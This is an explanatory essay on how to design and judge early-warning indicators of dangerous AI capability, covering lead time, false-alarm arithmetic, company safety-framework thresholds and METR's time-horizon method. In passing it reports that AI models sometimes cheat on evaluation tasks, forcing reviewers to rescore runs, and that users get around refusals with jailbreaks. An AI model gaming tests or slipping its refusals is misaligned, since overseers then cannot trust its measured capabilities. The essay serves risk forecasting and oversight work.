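# Design criteria for early-warning indicators of AI capability and risk

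## What an early-warning indicator is and how it is judged

An early-warning indicator of AI risk is a measurement repeated over time to warn people, while they can still act, that a dangerous AI capability or a sudden change in the pace of AI progress is coming. Intelligence agencies have long watched troop movements for signs of war, and bank supervisors have long watched lending for signs of a financial crisis. Governments, AI companies and forecasters now want something similar for AI, because some defences take months or years to prepare and so must be started before a dangerous model appears.

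The *outcome* is the event or state that the indicator should warn of. The *threat model* is the chain of steps by which an AI capability would lead to harm. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives the example of an AI model that can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. For a biological weapon, the threat model is roughly that someone without training wants to cause mass harm, a widely available model supplies instructions and corrects mistakes, the person succeeds in making the weapon where they would otherwise have failed, and they release it. The outcome is the existence of a model that can give a novice this help.

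One candidate indicator is the share of expert-written virology questions that a model answers correctly. Another is the result of an uplift study, which compares novices working with the model to novices working without it. The question score is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what one wants to know. Karnofsky points out that a model able to answer questions about biological weapons could still be far short of reliably advising an amateur. Writing down the steps from a high score to actual danger makes this gap visible. If novices fail mostly because of clumsy laboratory work, question scores can rise for years without any change in the danger.

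An indicator's usefulness depends on six criteria: lead time, specificity, repeatable measurement that takes few resources, robustness to noise, independence from self-report, and ability to distinguish between hypotheses.

### Lead time and usable margin

Lead time is the time between an indicator reaching its warning value and the outcome. Indicators that do well here tend to sit early in a chain of causes. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. A test for such a component can fire while the full capability is still missing. (How long before is another matter, since a single new model could acquire several of the missing components at once.)

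National productivity statistics fail on this criterion. They measure real effects, but only after firms have adopted the technology, so a warning based on them would come after a dangerous capability already existed. Early in 2026, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found no aggregate effect of AI in these statistics yet. Language models drafted the report, and human researchers directed and checked it.

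Even a long lead time is worth only what remains after people have done their part:

usable margin = lead time − (time to measure + time to report + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose an indicator has a lead time of 36 weeks. Testers need 2 weeks to run the measurement and 4 to write it up, officials need 8 to decide, and the company needs 16 to put the safeguards in place. These delays add up to 30 weeks, which leaves a usable margin of 6 weeks. If testers run the measurement only every 26 weeks, a model could cross the warning value the day after one round and go unnoticed until the next. In that worst case, the margin is minus 20 weeks. If faster progress halves the lead time to 18 weeks while the delays stay the same, the margin is minus 12 weeks even with prompt testing.

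*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) simulates capability testing over time and identifies two ways testing can fail: this lag in noticing a crossed threshold, and bias in the estimate of how dangerous the models are. The simulations suggest that uncertainty about how capabilities grow and competition between AI companies contribute to both.

The time to decide may be the hardest term to reduce. AI systems have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests that were expected by their designers to stay difficult for years, yet Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones. Given that record, it is optimistic to assume that a decision will take only 8 weeks.

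### Specificity and the arithmetic of false alarms

An indicator's *sensitivity* is the share of coming outcomes for which it fires. Its *specificity* is the share of cases with no coming outcome in which it does not fire. One minus specificity is the false-alarm rate.

Karnofsky's "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, has high specificity for the novice-and-weapon outcome. The model has to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon, so few harmless models would pass. A virology question set has much lower specificity, because a model can know the answers and still be of little help to an amateur.

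Malaria testing is a close parallel. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* distinguishes a blood test's ability to find parasites from its ability to show that malaria is causing a patient's fever. Where much of the population carries the parasite anyway, an accurate test for it is poor evidence about the cause of a fever. Likewise, a question set can measure knowledge of virology accurately but be poor evidence about what novices can do with that knowledge.

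How far an alarm should move anyone's belief follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the outcome before the reading, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the reading is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For an alarm, it equals sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate.

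When an outcome is unlikely to begin with, reducing false alarms does more than raising sensitivity to make an indicator's alarms reliable. If the outcome has a 10% chance of occurring within a year, its odds are 1 to 9. An indicator with sensitivity 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of 4, so an alarm raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. In 100 such situations, the indicator would fire in 8 of the 10 where the outcome is coming and in 18 of the other 90, so 8 of its 26 alarms would be true. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05 raises the likelihood ratio to 16 and the probability after an alarm to 64%. Perfect sensitivity with the original false-alarm rate would raise that probability only to 36%.

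The prior matters as much as the instrument. With sensitivity at 0.8 throughout, an alarm leads to these probabilities:

| Probability before the alarm | After it, false-alarm rate 0.2 | After it, false-alarm rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% |

Two officials who accept the same test and see the same alarm can therefore disagree about whether to act, even if neither has made an arithmetic error.

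The Central Intelligence Agency sponsored research on using this rule for warnings of war. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence while a machine updated the odds. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on the exact figures. Defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much in words, but less visibly. Both points apply to AI, where it is also impossible to measure a warning's sensitivity from past cases if the capability has never existed. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 would be somebody's judgement, but they are still worth writing down because they show how good a test must be before its alarm makes the outcome more likely than not.

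### Cost, noise and independence

Testers can run an automated question set cheaply on every new model soon after it appears. An uplift study is expensive and hard to repeat because it needs recruits, supervision and often weeks of work, and by the time it ends, a newer model may have replaced the one the participants used. Frequent repetition matters because results become outdated. Zlotnick makes the general point that evidence about a changing situation is useful only for a limited time, and a test run last year on a model from that year is a clear example.

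Cheap tests can become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models all score near the top and scores stop rising. Test questions also leak into training data. Writing new questions every month and keeping test sets secret help with both problems. But each new set of questions makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, and that comparison is a major reason for repeating a test.

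Few indicators are less noisy than the computing power used to train leading models. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, cites data showing that it doubled about every six months over a decade. Stock prices are much noisier. Korinek values them because investors look ahead, but calls financial markets "inherently noisy and prone to booms and busts", so a jump in AI shares could reflect either news about AI or investors' mood.

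For some noisy quantities, changes are more useful than levels. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a survey question can shift experts' estimates of when human-level AI will arrive by ten to fifteen years. They give little weight to the specific dates and much more to the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models. They rate such signals on consistency and independence, and explicitly not on accuracy in predicting a date, so a highly rated signal may still track the wrong thing.

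Self-reports are figures about a company's models or work that no outsider has checked, such as its statement of how much of its AI research its own models now do. A score is independent of the company if an outside body obtains it by running a released model on secret problems of its own. Some scores are less independent than they look. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's result. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and released a substantially different one. Sarma and colleagues, who recount both episodes, add that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than the developers' own. For any score, it helps to know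 who paid for the test, who saw the questions, who ran the test, and which version of the model was tested.

### Telling rival hypotheses apart

Specificity compares a world in which the outcome is coming with one in which it is not. Forecasters often need to compare other hypotheses, such as steady progress and progress that speeds up because AI systems do more of the work of building AI. An indicator distinguishes between two hypotheses if its reading is much more probable under one than under the other. If the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is near 1, the reading gives little reason to favor either hypothesis, however precise it is.

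Zlotnick's example from war warning shows how easily that happens. Suppose an analyst judges that troops are twice as likely to move to a border if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a report of troop movements is evidence of war. Late in a crisis, the same report may be almost no evidence at all. By then the analyst has replaced the broad alternative, that war is not imminent, with a more specific one, heavy pressure short of invasion, and a government applying that pressure would move troops too.

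People who expect larger training runs to keep producing better models expect spending on training compute to rise for some years, and so do many who expect diminishing returns. A rise in spending therefore does little to distinguish the two views, and the improvement in capability from each increase in compute is a better indicator. Sarma and colleagues similarly match each of their indicators to the dispute it bears on. Results on problems unlike anything in the training data bear on whether present methods can reach genuine reasoning. The share of AI research done by AI systems bears on whether progress will speed itself up, and productivity figures bear on the gap between what AI can do and what it changes in the economy.

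### When the criteria conflict

No indicator does well on all six criteria. Training compute passes on noise but fails on discrimination. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains, but they think companies can track it far more reliably than outsiders can. The sharpest conflict is between lead time and specificity. Suppose the virology question set has a usable margin of 6 weeks and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Suppose also that a limit eval has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 but fires later, 25 weeks before the outcome, and takes 20 weeks to run. With the other delays unchanged, the limit eval's usable margin is 25 − (20 + 4 + 8 + 16), or minus 23 weeks. The question set would give officials a 31% belief with six weeks to spare, while the limit eval would give them a 64% belief 23 weeks too late for the safeguards.

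Karnofsky eases the conflict by using tests that take few resources to run as a source of reassurance. If a model must pass an easy test to have any chance at the limit eval, failing the easy test is strong evidence of safety. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass. Failing would then lower a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous to about 0.2%, while passing would raise it only to 18%. The method works while models still fail the easy tests. Once they pass, these tests no longer provide reassurance or convincing evidence of danger, so only the resource-intensive limit eval remains.

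Banking supervisors have faced the same problem with far more data, including a record of real crises to test against. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, judges indicators partly by whether their timing and stability meet policymakers' needs. Two measures consistently beat the rest, and which of them was better depended on how much notice supervisors needed. The gap between the ratio of credit to national output and its usual level was best at long horizons, and the share of income spent on servicing debt was best at short ones.

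AI forecasters had identified the choice of indicators as an open research question by 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that 15 of 32 invited experts proposed research questions and 12 of them then rated the list. "What are the most useful indicators" scored 4.10 out of 5 for importance, against an average of 3.83, and how to judge the quality of a metric's signal scored 4.20. Only eight or nine people rated each of these, so the ranking is rough. The question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest, at 4.62.

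People who design indicators weigh the six criteria differently, which has led to four views. The threshold view, which includes Karnofsky's published criteria for "tripwires", ties an indicator to a specific threat and sets in advance the value at which someone must act. The trend view prefers quantities that change continuously, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Supporters of a third view would measure the work inside AI companies, because they expect the automation of AI research to show there first. Finally, some forecasters judge an indicator by how well it distinguishes between rival forecasts, which they can quantify with a value-of-information measure.

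## The case for thresholds tied to a threat

Because defences can take so long to prepare, people who favour thresholds want AI companies to decide before any alarm which capability would be dangerous and what they will do when a model has it. Karnofsky calls this promise an *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, known as the tripwire, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary it will delay releasing or developing the model until it does.

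Tying thresholds to a threat can widen the usable margin, which was only 6 weeks in the earlier 36-week example. If officials agree in advance what a reading will mean, they save up to 8 weeks of deciding, and the margin grows to as much as 14 weeks. If the company has also built its safeguards beforehand, it saves up to 16 more weeks and the margin approaches 30, but it can do this only if it knows which danger to prepare for. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If that is right, few tests could give a warning early enough to start the work, and companies would have to begin from a written description of the danger.

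With a threshold, people can also accept the same rule even if they disagree about when a capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year and someone who expects it in twenty years will read most evidence differently, but both can agree to a duty that takes full effect only once the capability exists. Karnofsky adds that companies can then prioritise the most important safeguards without slowing their work unnecessarily.

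### Karnofsky's five criteria

At the end of 2024, most thresholds came from AI companies, which had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky tried to supply reasons in a paper written at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He drew on conversations with company staff, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject specialists. He is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

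He proposes six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for the automation of AI research. His criteria are easiest to follow in the tripwire for novice weapon-makers. A model crosses it by being able to advise someone with a college education and moderate time and money, but no deep expertise, as well as a human expert could. With that advice, the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

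Karnofsky first asks for a plausible threat model, meaning a plausible way that releasing the AI model widely without special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces. For example, few people know how to make biological weapons, and even fewer both know how and want to. A widely available expert adviser would increase that number. However, Karnofsky claims only that a human expert *might* be able to coach a novice remotely, and researchers were still testing this when he wrote. Governments could also reduce the threat without any change in the model, for example by restricting access to made-to-order DNA.

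He also requires that the safeguards be hard to provide. If a quick, cheap fix exists, a company should apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible, and a tripwire adds little. The novice adviser meets this requirement because it calls for two safeguards that companies could not guarantee in 2024. Users must be unable to get around the model's refusals with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaks), and thieves must be unable to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model.

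Karnofsky requires the potential damage to be very large, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, even after society has reacted to the new capability. This excludes AI-assisted fraud, for example, which might pay well at first, but banks would see the early cases and spend more on detection before the losses grew too large. For biological weapons, he points to COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output. He is less confident about his cyber tripwires, where the damage is harder to estimate.

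The description of a tripwire should be specific enough to help testers design a limit eval. The decisive experiment would be an uplift study in which capable novices tried to make and release a real weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, testers would use laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, with a pathogen that poses a similar technical challenge but does not spread between people. If a model passes, it might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but no practical test would remain to settle the question. Karnofsky therefore argues that the company should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

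Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon. Karnofsky does not forecast dates, but he mostly keeps to skills that some human experts already have and that a remote worker could use, such as advising someone through messages, pictures and video. He also omits some capabilities when another tripwire would give early warning of them, which is one reason AI research stands in for research in fields such as robotics.

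The novice tripwire meets all five criteria, but that assessment rests more on judgement than on evidence. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody had published an in-depth threat model for any of the six, and his damage figures were based on rough estimates. The criteria also help choose which danger to warn about but not when the warning should come, and a model that has crossed the tripwire is already dangerous. Tests that are easier to run, and that a model must pass on the way to the limit eval, could give earlier warning, but Karnofsky gives no rule for how far below the tripwire to set them.

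### How companies separate the warning from the danger

Karnofsky traces the idea of tripwires to 2023. After the launch of ChatGPT, several groups set out to create tests for dangerous capabilities or to have governments require them. Such tests could warn developers of an extreme risk before the public encountered it, but a test result does not commit anyone to act. Late that year, companies began to publish thresholds with promises tied to them.

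Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describes the original design: Anthropic defined capability levels, attached safeguards to each, and promised to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. Google DeepMind (2024) followed with its own framework in May 2024. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, later compared twelve company policies and found conditions for halting development plans in eight of them. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

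Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit gap between warning and danger. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause such harm. It then sets an *alert threshold* below that level, with a safety buffer between them, to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

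Suppose, as a made-up example, that the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 2 points a month, and the company tests every six months. A model just under the alert threshold could gain 12 points before the next test, so the threshold needs a 12-point buffer and can be no higher than 68. If progress doubled to 4 points a month, a model could gain 12 points in three months. The company would then have to test every three months or lower the alert threshold to 56.

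Google DeepMind allows for both remedies. It may also move the threshold the other way if a model triggers the alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable. That is a sensible way to deal with a false alarm, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own alarm was false. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe risks at lower levels of capability. They apply to weapons and to AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), but not yet to cyberattacks or manipulation.

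In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the gap is the step between two named levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High must have safeguards, so the company gets some notice before Critical. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. Another, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted the removal of the earlier Low and Medium levels, which had helped outsiders place a model on a scale from harmless to critical. The step is useful only if testers can tell which level a model has reached. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not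 rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra.

Anthropic used to leave the required gap between a model's capabilities and its thresholds to judgement. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed it to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that had passed them and had the required safeguards.

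Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), effective in July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports with external review. Notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix. The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical or biological weapons in May. But warning of an approaching danger now seems to depend more on when the Risk Reports come out and how candid they are.

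### Key risk indicators and the frameworks' marks

Risk managers in other industries use *key risk indicators*, which are measurable proxies for the level of a risk. Each has a threshold at which the organisation must do more to control the risk. For example, a bank might track the share of borrowers who are late with payments, because that share tends to rise before the bank's losses do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark in which the indicator is one part of a larger process. An organisation first sets its risk tolerance, for example less than a 1% chance a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It then works out how the harm could happen and chooses risk indicators from that analysis. It pairs each risk threshold with a threshold for a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards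 work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. Finally, it must show that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.

In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, marked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked only the text of each framework, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial marking, and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

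Three of the criteria below concern key risk indicators. The fourth concerns how often companies run their tests, which limits how much warning any indicator can give.

| Company | Thresholds described in words | Thresholds given as numbers | Risk outside the model monitored | Frequency of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
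| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

No company scored above 25% for numerical thresholds. Companies typically referred to "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help would count as meaningful. One of the few exceptions was OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which would be met if models made a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

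The third column matters because a model can become more dangerous while its capabilities stay the same. Attackers may acquire new skills, or extracting dangerous help from a model may become easier. A company that tests only the model would miss both changes.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for testing frequency because it tied its tests both to fixed periods and to increases in training compute. METR found some provision on evaluation frequency in nine of the twelve policies, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave these four companies 10% or less. A policy can include a provision on frequency without committing the company to a schedule, and without a schedule nobody can work out how large the safety buffer has to be.

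The marks need careful interpretation. Companies earn marks for having a threshold, so a company could score well with one set too high to catch anything. A company with strong internal practices but a public document that lacks detail would score badly. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. The marks for Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply to versions of their frameworks that both companies have since replaced.

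### When a threshold becomes inconvenient

Critics of thresholds can use these marks as evidence. A company that does not define a threshold clearly has to interpret it as a model gets close, and by then a strict reading could delay a valuable product. A senior executive usually does the interpreting. OpenAI's framework gives its leadership all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final determination to the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

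Some companies also judge risk by comparison with their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a Meta model could stay below the threshold because a competitor has a similar one. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

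Companies can also change the thresholds themselves. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described a threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 changed the comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the example of a doubling. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026 and published five versions of its policy between then and July.

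Defenders of thresholds reply that outsiders know about these changes because the companies had published something to compare them with. Outsiders could compare Grok 4 with xAI's draft, for example, only because xAI had published it. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that explicit risk tolerances provide a reference point that makes weaker standards visible.

This is a good reply, but it depends on thresholds being precise. The change at Google DeepMind is easy to see because "doubling" is a quantity, but a change from one vague phrase to another could go unnoticed. Outsiders also need to know why a company made a change. Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so a reader cannot easily tell whether those companies had learned something or were retreating from their commitments.

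Visibility alone does not make a company keep its promise. California's SB-53 adds some enforcement, with fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, since loosely worded promises are harder to break.

Clymer and colleagues use thresholds more modestly. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, they proposed two thresholds for the automation of AI research as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A company reaches the first when going without AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The definition is clear but can't be tested directly, because no company will run that experiment. Companies and governments can still use it to see what to prepare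 for.

In the 36-week example, this approach would add back the 8 weeks for deciding but could still save the 16 weeks for building safeguards, leaving a margin of 22 weeks. Preparing in advance would therefore save twice as much time as deciding in advance. The two are hard to separate in practice, though, because a company that expects to reinterpret the threshold on reaching it has less reason to spend two years preparing.

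## The case for continuous trend measures

A threshold test gives only a yes or no for each model and discards most of what the testers could have learned. Suppose they test whether each of five successive models can complete a ten-hour software task. If the longest tasks the models can complete take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the testers record four failures and a pass. They record the same results if the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. In the first case, measuring the lengths would have let them forecast the pass after about three models and notice if the doublings started to come faster. In the second, nobody could have forecast the pass from the earlier measurements. People who favour trend measures expect AI progress to look more like the first case.

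The best-known continuous trend measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses task length as the time a skilled human needs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount that Steinhardt compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped guide climate strategy around the world. They accept the comparison only in part, because instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, whereas a time horizon is an estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and statistical model.

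### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It reasoned that AI agents often fail because they cannot string together a long sequence of actions, even when they have the skill for each step. Task length should therefore be a good guide to difficulty, and METR found that the time human experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

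Version 1.1 of METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer. The short tasks include looking up a fact. The long ones include speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper. METR starts by paying skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8. One slow person distorts it less than they would distort an ordinary average.) Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human times, usually because too few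 people succeeded, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire, because its contractors start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Next, the AI model attempts every task six times on its own, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and score them again. All this takes METR at least one to two weeks per model.

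Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For each model, the original version of the method assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how able the model is, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time tasks double in length. METR gives less weight to large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

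At a success rate of 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, which gives

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, with a logarithm of about 1.39, so

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

A hypothetical model with α = 3.54 and β = 0.6, with time measured in minutes, has a 50% horizon of 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. It would complete 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes. Because the 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of five in this example, a time horizon is ambiguous without its success rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

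A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Even at the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5, with a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

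### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the record of who got what right.

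In the simplest form of the theory, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Those scores have log-odds of about +1 and −1, so the hard benchmark is two units harder. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which has log-odds of 0. Model B is therefore one unit more able than model A, and its predicted score on the easy benchmark is 88%. With many models and benchmarks, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

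The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suits a long series because old benchmarks can drop out and harder ones can come in, as long as some models have been tested on both. But an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. METR ties ability to human working time, which is easy to picture, but it can do so only for tasks that someone has timed or estimated. Epoch uses no outside scale, which allows it to combine benchmarks on very different subjects.

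The latest figures for the pace of the ECI come from a Russian news article of November 2026, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, which keeps an internal version, reports 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference could come from the later period or from how OpenAI builds its version, so it is weak evidence of a speed-up. (Anthropic has a version too, and the cause of its faster rise since October 2025 is in dispute.)

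### A worked forecast

A trend can be used to estimate when a model might reach a level that no model has reached yet. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings.

How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and METR (2026) gave three when it released version 1.1 of the suite in January.

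| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 25 months | About March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | About June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | About January 2027 |

METR calculated these doubling times before it corrected a mistake in March 2026. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models, so the true doubling times are probably somewhat longer and the two earlier dates are probably somewhat too early.

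The ECI offers a rough cross-check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, and at 16.4 points a year, about every 111 days. These estimates are close to METR's figure since 2023, but they don't independently confirm it because the rule came from models that METR had already measured.

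A stated forecast can be checked before it comes due. In January 2026, before she had seen Opus 4.6, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By early March, with ten months still to go, she thought this much too conservative. Someone waiting for a model to pass a month-long task would have learned almost nothing from Opus 4.6, since it would have failed.

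A trend also gives a rule for how far below a tripwire to set the warning. Karnofsky's criteria don't include one. Suppose officials must prepare for a 167-hour horizon, and measuring, reporting, deciding and acting take 30 weeks in total, as in the earlier example. They then have to start this process 30 weeks before the horizon reaches 167 hours. At that point the horizon is about 80 hours if it doubles every 197 days, about 55 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and about 32 hours if it doubles every 89 days. A cautious official would choose 32 hours and accept that the warning might come many months before it was needed.

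This plan has a serious problem because all three warning levels are above 16 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements in that range are unreliable with the suite it was using.

### Uncertainty in the horizons and in the trend

The published intervals are wide. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the 131-day doubling time, the one-month horizon would be 21 months away if the model's true horizon were at the bottom of that range and 6 months away if it were at the top. Cotra notes that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so the low end of the interval implies almost no progress between the two.

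The intervals are wide mostly because long tasks are scarce. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This helped lower the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks, and the completion times for the other 26 are estimates.

The March correction concerned regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve, and for a model that passes most tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, by roughly a sixth. At the 131-day doubling time, that moves the forecast's one-month date by only about five weeks, far less than the choice of starting year does.

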